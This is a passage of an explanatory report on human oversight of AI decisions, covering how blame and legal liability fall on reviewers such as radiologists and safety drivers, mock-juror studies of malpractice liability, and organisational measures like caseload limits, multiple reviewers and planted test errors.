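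Punishing the driver also did nothing to correct the faults in the cars. Uber corrected them through changes the driver had no power to make. It restored the second operator, installed cameras that send an alert when a driver looks away, left the factory-fitted braking on and reprogrammed the software to allow for people crossing the road at any point. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact.

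The safety driver was on the loop, since the car drove itself unless she intervened. In a wrongful arrest that Green describes, the Detroit police were closer to the position of a reviewer. They arrested a man because facial recognition software had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. Representatives of the three companies behind the software blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who called the investigative work "sloppy" and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined.

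The chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, so no officer should have arrested anybody based on a match alone. But Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers, because they gave officers such an unreliable tool and relied on them to notice every error.

### Forty-one policies

Green argues that governments write this shift of blame into their rules. He surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

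He finds two flaws in all three approaches. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Much of his evidence resembles the experiments on automation bias, but he also cites research on American courts that use software to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Judges often overruled recommendations to release people before trial, and they added bias by often treating black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

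The second flaw is that promising oversight makes bad systems look safe and moves accountability from the leaders who choose them to the staff who use them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS, the risk-scoring software, might be inaccurate or biased. It still let judges consult the scores in sentencing, so long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have decided whether it was good enough. The court avoided that decision by relying on the judge's discretion.

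The phrase "human in the loop" can give companies the same cover. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares its use to greenwashing, in which a firm advertises its virtues and leaves out uncomfortable facts. The phrase comes from control engineering, where sensors send information to a person and her instructions go back to the machine. Wilson and colleagues argue that a system for making decisions about people usually has no such circuit. They also note that in everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping her informed. A bank can therefore use the phrase to suggest that its clerk controls the software when she only sees its results.

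Their paper makes an argument without new data, so it can't show how often companies mislead people in this way. The phrase can also be useful if the speaker defines it, as Baum and Laux do. But Wilson and colleagues sensibly suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. To answer, the clinic that told the woman a doctor had read her scan would need to know how often its radiologists correct the software.

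Green's first claim is too sweeping. He acknowledges that child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their program's errors, so some people can oversee some systems. For his second claim, his survey covers what policies require but not who took the blame when those systems failed. He illustrates that with individual cases. Ten of the survey's 41 documents concern risk-assessment tools that he selected because they were controversial and high-stakes. The survey also predates the final version of the EU's AI Act, whose duties on deployers imply that employers should take at least some of the blame for badly prepared reviewers.

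### Asking the leaders first

Green wants to replace reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, a government agency must give a written justification for using the algorithm at all. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the case for using an algorithm is weaker the more the decision depends on individual judgement and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency plans to have staff check the results, it must show by experiment that they can, testing lay people first and then practitioners, and it must keep monitoring them once the system is in use.

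In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

If Detroit had followed this procedure, the police chief would have had to say in advance how his officers would tell the one correct match from the 24 false ones. After the arrest, people could have questioned the chief about that answer and the detective about the investigation. Responsibility would have been clearer before the harm, when someone could still have prevented it.

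Green's own argument suggests a weakness in the procedure. If councillors approve a long technical report without understanding it, they add another nominal approval, and the police chief can then blame them as well. The proposal still improves on a bare requirement for human review because it leaves a public record of what the leaders claimed to know, but it works only if someone on the council is able and willing to refuse.

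### In defence of a named reviewer

Defenders of human approval can reply that a patient can question a named person much more easily than everyone involved in supplying and using the software. The woman with the missed tumour may be able to find out who signed her report, even though she doesn't know who trained the software, who chose it or who decided how many scans a radiologist should read in an hour. If the radiologist tells her that she had 40 seconds per scan and had never heard that the software performs poorly on dense tissue, the patient knows where to ask next.

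This is a good argument for having a named person, but it depends on her being free to say such things. A radiologist who expects to take all the blame has good reason to say as little as possible, and her employer may prefer that too. She is most useful to the patient as the first person to be questioned, but treating her as the only person responsible makes it more likely that nobody else will be.

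Defenders also reply that bad review doesn't discredit all review. Cigna's 1.2-second refusals, for example, don't show that doctors should never assess insurance claims. Green accepts that better design could help somewhat, such as requiring people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion or to explain overrides in writing. But he doubts this would be enough, partly because the staff are often less accurate than the algorithm they check.

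He also argues that perfect oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose. If an official corrected every error in a system for tracking political protesters, the government could boast that the system was accurate. That is a reason to ban such a system, but it has little force against software that looks for tumours, where a reviewer who actually caught the errors would rightly make the system more acceptable.

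Even a conscientious reviewer may be unable to say who else was at fault. The safety driver in Tempe probably couldn't have explained why Uber's software failed to recognise a pedestrian. Investigators worked that out from the car's data, its cameras, phone records and interviews. A missed tumour rarely gets an investigation like that, so the patient may never learn of anyone responsible except the radiologist who signed the report.

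## Who is legally liable when an approved AI decision causes harm?

The woman whose tumour went undetected can sue without knowing everyone who was at fault. She needs a defendant who can pay and whose mistake she can prove. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* why in England that usually means the radiologist and the employing hospital. National Health Service guidance says that a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for a decision made with AI's support.

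### The claim against the radiologist and her hospital

To win a negligence claim, the woman must show that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, breached it and harmed her as a result. The radiologist clearly owed her that duty. To decide whether it was breached, an English court asks whether a responsible body of radiologists would have accepted what this one did. American courts traditionally asked whether a doctor had used the skill and knowledge that doctors normally possess, and some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done.

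Missing a tumour isn't automatically a breach of duty, because careful radiologists miss some. If the radiologist studied the images and overlooked a shadow that most colleagues would also have overlooked, the patient may lose her case. If she signed without opening the images, her agreement with the software is hardly a defence. Even then, the patient has to show that finding the tumour earlier would have made a difference to her.

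If the woman proves that the radiologist was negligent, the hospital will normally pay, because vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs closely connected with an employee's work. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, a bioethics paper, points out that this protects clinicians financially but not from the professional and personal damage of a lawsuit.

The woman could also sue the hospital for its own failures, such as not training staff to use the software. If the radiologist had 40 seconds per scan and had never heard about the software's weaknesses, this claim would describe what went wrong much better. But Lawton and colleagues think the claim against the clinician is easier to establish. It requires less evidence and a shorter chain of causes, and the damages can still come from an employer with money. The woman's lawyer therefore has good reason to concentrate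 on the radiologist, even if the hospital was more to blame.

### The claim against the provider

The woman could try to hold the provider liable for a defective product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. She wouldn't have to prove that the provider was careless, but Lawton and colleagues describe several other obstacles:

- Software supplied without hardware doesn't appear to count as a product under the Act.
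- The court judges whether a product was defective when the producer supplied it, so an update that later made the software worse is irrelevant.
- A producer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.
- Finding and proving a defect in opaque software takes expensive experts.

One false negative is also weak evidence that the software is defective. Software that misses 5 per cent of tumours may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, and this woman may be among the 5 per cent. To prove a defect, she would need results from thousands of other patients' scans, which the provider and its customers hold. An ordinary negligence claim against the provider would be hard to prove for similar reasons.

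The hospital might still recover some of the money. Suppose a court awards the woman £400,000 and would attribute a quarter of the responsibility to the provider. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the hospital or radiologist could ask the provider for £100,000. But they would first have to show that the provider was liable to the woman, which she found so difficult. The provider's contract may also exclude such claims. That doesn't stop the woman from claiming against the provider, because she never agreed to the exclusion, but it can leave the hospital with the whole loss.

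*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* argues that this imbalance gives developers no incentive to improve their systems beyond what profit requires. This slightly overstates the problem, because hospitals can stop buying bad software and regulators can take unsafe medical devices off the market. But neither makes a developer pay for the harm from tumours its product has already missed.

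Having a human approve an AI's result may protect the developer from liability. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, suggests that, roughly, the developer is liable if an autonomous tool fails in correct use, and the clinician is liable if the tool only assists her. The review isn't a legal authority, and courts may not divide liability so neatly. Under that division, though, the developer would pay for a missed tumour if the software sent the report by itself, but not if a radiologist signed it. A developer that hasn't agreed to accept liability therefore has a financial reason to call its software an assistant, however little the radiologist adds.

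### When agreeing and overriding are both risky

A clinician can get into trouble whether she accepts an AI's result or overrides it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to reassure the patient and document her reasons for not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable for the delay if the lump turns out to be cancer.

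A needless biopsy rarely leads to a large claim, but a missed cancer often does. If a missed cancer costs a purely self-interested radiologist 20 times as much as a needless biopsy, the earlier formula for overrides implies that she must be more than 95 per cent sure a suspicious result is wrong before she dismisses it.

When the software finds nothing, wrongly agreeing with it is the more serious mistake, because it means missing a cancer. The same radiologist would therefore order more tests if she thought there was even a 5 per cent chance that the software was wrong. Fear of liability thus pushes her towards more tests whether or not the software finds something. That will sometimes save a patient's life, but it does little to encourage her to judge each scan on its merits.

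Doctors seem to expect to be blamed. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study on AI in psychiatry, physicians disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation. But one thought that "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor". The physicians also worried about the legal risk of acting against an AI's advice.

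### What mock jurors decide

Too few medical AI cases have gone to trial to show how juries treat these doctors, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality, and the researchers randomly varied what each participant was told about AI. In the version about bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, the results were as follows.

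| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors were much harsher when the AI had found what he missed, which Bernstein calls an "AI penalty". The AI's agreement gave him little protection. The 6-point difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, because at most about 260 jurors read each version.

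Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist far more. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is always right, and so have little sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it. This doesn't obviously explain why the information also helped a doctor who had agreed with the AI. Perhaps jurors took the error rate as evidence that the AI's clean results were usually safe to rely on. Either way, a hospital that has measured how often its software is wrong can better defend its radiologists.

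The order of work also affects how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when he had looked both before and after.

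A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk by making radiologists read every scan twice. But in Schlicker and colleagues' heartbeat experiment, judging first didn't make doctors more accurate when the AI was failing, so jurors may be rewarding a careful procedure that doesn't help patients. It is also unknown whether a second look reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026), as it did for the woman with the tumour.

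*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examined whether the law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departs from standard care. In March 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

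*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. It included German doctors because German courts usually rely on an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether there was a breach. The table groups both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

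| Dose the doctor gave | The AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The larger dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Larger | The same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Larger | The standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated the doctor about 1.2 points higher when the AI agreed with her, whichever dose she gave. They rated her only about 0.7 points higher when she gave the standard dose. A doctor who followed unusual AI advice was therefore rated slightly higher than one who ignored it and gave the standard dose. Tobia and colleagues conclude that liability law may encourage doctors to follow AI rather than discourage them.

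Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern held, but it had become much weaker among Americans. The AI's agreement now added about 0.4 points and the standard dose about 0.3. Attitudes may have changed, or the slightly different wording of the question may have mattered. German doctors were more lenient overall, and rated the larger dose recommended by the AI as highly as the standard one.

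These experiments leave out much of a real case. Participants heard no competing experts and didn't discuss the verdict with other jurors. The German doctors worked at university hospitals and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than court-appointed experts. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although what lawyers expect a jury to do affects the settlement. Still, given these findings, an unsure doctor has a legal reason to agree with the software. If she does so without judging the case herself, the law has encouraged the nominal approval that requiring her signature was supposed to prevent.

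### Liability sinks and the case against shielding doctors

Lawton and colleagues compare a clinician in this position to a heat sink, the part of a computer that absorbs unwanted heat. She becomes a "liability sink" because she absorbs the legal consequences of the AI's recommendation with little control over the system's development, testing or introduction into the hospital. Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at a hospital group in Bradford, describes himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests.

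Elish's moral crumple zone is mainly about public blame, whereas the liability sink is about who loses in court. Lawton and colleagues argue that the liability sink also harms patients. Doctors who feel responsible for harming a patient can become depressed and even suicidal, but they often recover partly by learning what went wrong. If nobody can explain the AI's mistake, they may learn only to stop using it. Other doctors may switch it off from the start to avoid the risk, even if it would have helped their patients.

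The opposing argument is that the person who makes the final decision should be liable for it. A clinician can examine the patient and refuse the software's advice, and the software's provider can do neither. If someone else pays for her mistakes, she has less reason to check the software's advice for mistakes.

Liu and Wu (2026) tested part of this argument in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They had 96 licensed doctors in China diagnose ten written cases. The doctors made a first diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then revise their diagnosis. Before starting, each group read a different statement about how responsibility was divided between doctors and the AI's developers.

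| Statement to the doctors | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No special statement | 59.2% |
| The doctor bears full responsibility | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the developer share it equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility is "dynamic", with a reminder whenever doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible didn't make them noticeably more accurate. Telling them that responsibility was shared equally may have made them less accurate, although the drop wasn't quite statistically significant compared with no statement. Their confidence also matched their accuracy less well. This gives some support to opponents of shielding, since doctors who think someone else shares responsibility may check less. It also suggests that a well-timed reminder is more effective than a general warning.

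Each group had only 24 doctors, so the study could have missed a 9-point rise or fall in accuracy caused by full responsibility. No doctor faced a lawsuit, and reading that a developer shares responsibility differs from having an insurer. The reminders might also lose their effect after doctors have seen them daily for a year.

Even if the radiologist were shielded from claims, a professional regulator could still discipline her for never opening the scan. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for clinicians and developers to pool the cost of AI-related harm through insurance. A developer whose contribution rose with its product's error rate would have a reason to improve the product, and the radiologist would still have a reason to check the scan, because she could lose her licence.

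They also suggest changing the software so that, for example, an AI system for diabetes shows the probable results of each treatment instead of recommending one. The doctor and patient would then choose together, and the doctor could fairly accept liability for a decision she understood. If the predictions were wrong, the provider should be liable, as with any other medical device. This approach works better for choosing a treatment than for reading a mammogram, where the patient's wishes don't affect whether there is a tumour.

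### Rules that name the doctor and rules that reach the provider

Japan has an unusually direct rule. In December, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2018) sent local health departments a notice about programs that use AI to support diagnosis and treatment. It describes AI as only a tool that presents information for one step of the doctor's judgement. The doctor diagnoses and treats, and "bears responsibility for the final judgement". An expert report that the notice relies on had included the qualification that the doctor makes the judgement "at least for the time being".

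The ministry based the notice on Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which allows only doctors to practise medicine. The notice is mainly meant to clarify that using AI doesn't allow an unlicensed person or a machine to practise medicine. It establishes who made the decision, but not how a court should divide liability for compensating a Japanese patient between the doctor, the hospital and the provider.

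The EU's new Product Liability Directive places liability first on the company that made the product. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. As before, a patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. Bauer notes in his 2026 paper on liability and oversight that she can also use new disclosure duties and ask the court to presume a defect or a causal link, for instance where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can then try to rebut that presumption.

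For a woman in Germany or France with the same missed tumour, this would remove several of the obstacles she would face in England. The provider couldn't argue that software isn't a product, reduce what it owes her because the radiologist also made a mistake, or rely on a contract term that excludes its liability to her. The radiologist's signature would therefore protect the provider much less than it does in England.

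Her claim would still require a defect, and software that performs as well as people are entitled to expect isn't defective just because it missed her tumour. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and lost data. If a bank wrongly refuses a man a loan, he has usually lost only money or an opportunity, which the directive doesn't cover.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped people like him by making it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. The European Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer finds no replacement being prepared. Claims that a bank, hospital or reviewer was careless therefore still depend mostly on national law. Europe has made it easier to bring claims against the provider of a dangerous product, but not against the organisations that use AI.

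### A pledge that only a careful provider can afford

Contracts don't have to shift losses to the user. A company could promise to pay its customers heavily if its human oversight fails, and customers could take the promise as evidence that the oversight is real. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer models how much of such a promise courts must enforce for this to work. The penalties in his model fall on companies that sell AI-assisted services, not on individual reviewers.

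Suppose a company sells hospitals a service in which AI reads scans and radiologists check the results. Hospitals can see the radiologists' training certificates but can't tell whether they would catch a mistake. A company with capable radiologists can afford to promise a large payment for each failure because it will seldom have to pay. A company that employs people just to click "approve" would have to pay too often to afford the same promise.

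The pledge must exceed the hospital's loss, because the hospital can't prove every failure. If a failure costs the hospital €90,000 and it can prove 60 per cent of failures, the company has to pledge €150,000 for each proven failure to cover the loss on average. In general, if *v* is the loss and *θ* the chance of proving a failure, the pledge must be at least *v*/*θ*. Bauer adds that *θ* falls when the hospital checks the work with an AI built on the same underlying model, since both AIs may make the same mistake.

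The company can't credibly promise to pay more than its capital and insurance allow, and courts may refuse to enforce a pledge above a certain multiple of the loss. For a pledge to work, both limits must be at least 1/*θ* times the loss, which is 1.67 times in this example. If courts enforce pledges only up to the actual loss, no pledge can work unless customers can prove every failure.

The largest agreed payment that courts will enforce may also depend on the market. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts have enforced an agreed payment unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that maintaining real human oversight could be such an interest. But if the payments courts enforce are too small, customers can't tell good oversight from bad and won't pay extra for it. No company then maintains it, so the courts see no interest to protect.

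With Bauer's figures for England, this circle has two stable outcomes, in which courts enforce either four times the loss or only the loss itself. If the multiple companies expect falls below 1.77, it keeps falling to one. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push it below 1.77, and restoring the insurance later wouldn't reverse the fall.

The model shows that capping penalties can weaken oversight, a risk that is easy to overlook because people usually worry that penalties are too harsh. Its numbers deserve much less confidence, because Bauer chose them from legal sources and his earlier work instead of estimating them from market data. He also knows of no court that has recognised this interest. He discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy.

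### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Lawyers offer a simpler test of whether liability makes people check AI. Some have filed documents citing court cases that a chatbot invented. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has reasonably inquired into its legal arguments. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted invented cases and then stood by them. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned in *Ayinde* that lawyers who cite invented cases could face proceedings for contempt of court.

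Checking a citation is much easier than finding a faint tumour, because the lawyer only has to look the case up. Suppose that one AI-drafted filing in 50 contains an invented case, and that looking up every citation in a filing takes 20 minutes and catches any invented cases. On the earlier formula, a selfish lawyer should check if she expects that filing an invented case would be worse for her than about 17 extra hours of work. A fine and a public reprimand should often be enough to make checking worthwhile, even allowing for the chance that nobody notices the invented case.

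Yet the cases have continued, and a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded hundreds of them worldwide by the end of 2025. So a clear duty and real penalties don't guarantee that people check. Some lawyers may not have known that chatbots invent court cases, and a penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know about the risk. Others may have been in a hurry.

But a growing number of cases involving invented citations doesn't show that sanctions fail to deter. If lawyers filed 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year and 100,000 the next, and the number with invented citations rose from 100 to 500, the rate would have halved. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, so they may find more of them even if lawyers file fewer. And many of the people caught were representing themselves, so they had no law licence to lose.

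Researchers could get closer to an answer by checking the citations in a random sample of filings from several courts, before and after some of them introduced tougher penalties. If invented cases declined more in those courts than in the others, the penalties probably worked. A similar study of radiologists would be much harder, because nobody can look up whether a scan contains a tumour.

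## How can an organisation make human approval count, and how can outsiders check it?

A reviewer needs time, information and authority to find a mistake. Her employer has to provide these, because the threat of a penalty doesn't, and outsiders need a way to check whether the employer has done so.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. They see the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk, so they ask what a person needs to prevent harm. The last column of the table lists possible ways for an outsider to check whether a reviewer meets each condition.

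| Condition | What the reviewer needs | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | Written authority to refuse, refusals that stood, and no penalty for making them |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise an error and know what to do about it | Evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and training on the AI's known failures |
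| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive, decide freely and act on the decision | Caseloads, minutes per case and breaks |
| Fitting intentions | The aim of reducing risk for the people affected | Targets, bonuses and other duties that conflict with the review |

The first three are much like Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility. The fourth is necessary because a responsible person may still do the job badly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overturns its high rankings of people of colour.

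An employer can also weaken its staff's intention to review decisions properly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and sent them debt notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

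A reviewer should be able to stop the software as well as correct individual decisions. Otherwise, if it keeps making the same error, she can only keep correcting it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends a formal way for staff to pause the whole system without risk of reprisal.

Knowledge is the hardest condition to meet, because an explanation from the AI isn't independent evidence. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictitious patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. By contrast, the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County had their own information about each family.

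Reviewers who have such evidence may still lose their advantage. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work that seemed to show people successfully checking AI models more capable than themselves. It finds that the people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A hospital should therefore check from time to time whether its radiologists still have information that the software lacks.

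### Judging first

Many employers could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had to think about a case first were less swayed by the system's answer, although they also liked the system less. But judging first didn't help in the heartbeat experiment, so the evidence is too mixed for employers to rely on this method to improve accuracy.

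Recording a person's first judgement also helps auditors. If radiologists write down their judgement before seeing the software's result, an auditor can later find out how often changes from "suspicious" to "clear" were mistakes. If they record only their final answer, the auditor can't tell whether they reached it themselves or copied the software's.

The drawback is that radiologists must read every scan in full. If a full reading takes six minutes and checking the software's result takes two, 1,000 scans take 100 hours to read in full and 33 hours to check. Hiding the software's result until after the first reading in a random tenth of cases would take about 40 hours in total and still show how often radiologists abandon a correct answer. EDPS similarly recommends periodically testing staff without the system's help, which would also reveal whether their own skills are fading.

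### Sending people only the uncertain cases

An organisation can give reviewers more time per case by letting the AI decide cases where its confidence appears high. In one version that Sterz and colleagues describe, the software produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The software decides if the list has only one entry, and a person chooses if it has several. For some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people could choose only from the list.

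This method misses any errors in cases that the AI does not mark as uncertain. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer has 1,000 minutes. If she spends a minute on each case and catches 40 per cent of the errors, 30 remain. Now suppose she instead spends five minutes on each of the 200 cases that the AI marks as uncertain, which include 30 of the errors. If she catches 80 per cent of those, six remain, along with the 20 in cases she never saw, so the total falls only from 30 to 26. If the uncertain cases had included only 20 of the errors, 34 would have remained, more than if she had reviewed every case.

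Someone should therefore also check a random sample of the high-confidence cases, although, like any later audit, this mainly helps people whose cases come afterwards. No person decides the high-confidence cases, so under the ICO's legal test the organisation can't claim meaningful human involvement in them.

Reviewers may prefer checking a selection of an AI's decisions to checking all of them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. Their preferences don't show which method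 catches more errors, but people who find their work pointless are unlikely to keep doing it carefully.

### Time and reasons

A sensible caseload depends on how long a proper review takes. If each review takes 12 minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, she can handle 30 cases a day. The EDPS recommends setting a maximum caseload for each shift, keeping reviewers free of other tasks while they review, and giving them breaks from high-stakes or distressing decisions. It doesn't specify a minimum review time, and no single figure would suit both a mammogram and a loan application. An organisation could make a reasonable estimate by timing competent people who do the same task without AI.

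Careful review may take a lot of staff time. Giving 12 minutes to each of the bank's 10,000 loan applications would take 2,000 hours a month, compared with 56 hours for the clerk who spends 20 seconds on each. If the bank can't spare that much time, it could review only refusals, or admit that the software decides and offer applicants a proper appeal.

Outsiders should ask for more than the average time reviewers spend on each decision. A recruiter who spends ten minutes on each candidate the software recommends and a few seconds on each of the others might average five minutes. Her employer should report times for rejections separately, along with the share that took less than, say, 30 seconds.

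A caseload limit gives reviewers more time, but it doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because checking can still be dull. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* warns that bank staff who check a reliable system can become complacent, as the safety driver in Tempe did.

Many organisations require a reviewer to give reasons when she overrides the AI. Sterz and colleagues suggest that this could deter her from overriding it if she doubts that she could justify the decision well in her report. Giving reasons also takes time. She may have to fill in a ten-minute form to override the AI, even when she is right, but click only once to agree with it.

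The employer can remove this imbalance by requiring reasons for agreement too. At two minutes each, reasons for 1,000 decisions would take about 33 hours. A likely problem is that reviewers will paste the same sentence into every file. The employer could make that harder by requiring them to give one fact from the record that supports the decision and that the AI didn't mention. An auditor could then check a few files to confirm that the fact is there.

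### A second reviewer

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal or other serious effects. A second person can either review the first person's decision or judge the case without knowing what the first person decided. Reviewing allows more reflection, but the first person's answer may influence the reviewer just as the AI's does.

The benefit depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. In the table's hypothetical example, an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. Each reviewer catches 75 per cent of the errors but wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct outputs, and one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

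| Who can overturn the AI | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| Either of two reviewers | 3 | 38 | 41 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Any two out of three reviewers | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Adding a second reviewer increases total errors if either reviewer alone can overturn the AI, because the organisation then gets both reviewers' false alarms. This rule may still be the best one for mammograms, where a missed tumour is much worse than a needless second appointment. Three reviewers who vote do best overall, but take three times as many hours as one.

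The EU's AI Act normally requires two people to verify a biometric identification. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) argues that the Act should require a third person if the aim is better judgement, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from combining their views. A second person may still help if the aim is to guard against a dishonest reviewer.

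These numbers are optimistic. Three radiologists who trained at the same hospital and have all seen the software mark a scan as clear may miss the same tumour, in which case requiring three signatures would catch few more errors than requiring one.

A second reviewer can also take over a task that conflicts with the first reviewer's job. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. If correcting it means inviting people who look less suitable, she can't do both fully. Someone with no stake in filling the post is better placed to check for unfairness.

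### Why the override rate misleads

Organisations often count overrides to show that their reviewers are active, but good and bad reviewers can have the same override rate. A radiologist who overrides software in 2 per cent of cases, for example, may be catching every error of software that is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, or only a fifth of the errors of software that is wrong in 10 per cent. The same problem arises with VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. EDPS reports that an external audit found officers following the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, which may mean that they trusted it too much or that it was usually right. To find out, an auditor needs cases where somebody already knows the right answer.

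A sudden change in the override rate can still be a useful warning. If the rate falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent in a month without a software update, a manager should find out whether caseloads have risen.

### Planting errors

Airports have the same difficulty judging the officers who check X-ray images of luggage. Real bombs are so rare that an officer might never see one, and a manager can't tell whether someone who has found none is careful or inattentive. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The software adds a recorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, and the officer gets immediate feedback on whether she caught it. Many countries require the method, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many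 of these images.

A hospital could do something similar. Suppose it inserts 60 old scans with known tumours among its radiologists' ordinary work, each with a false software result saying that the scan is clear. The radiologists catch 45 of the 60, or 75 per cent. Because 60 is a small number, their true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is

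√(0.75 × 0.25 / 60) ≈ 0.056

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives about 11 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 64 to 86 per cent. Halving its width would take four times as many planted errors, or 240. The result describes the department better than it describes any one radiologist, who may have seen only a few of the 60. Testing one radiologist this precisely would take a long time. If one scan in every 100 is a test, she has to read 6,000 scans to see 60 tests.

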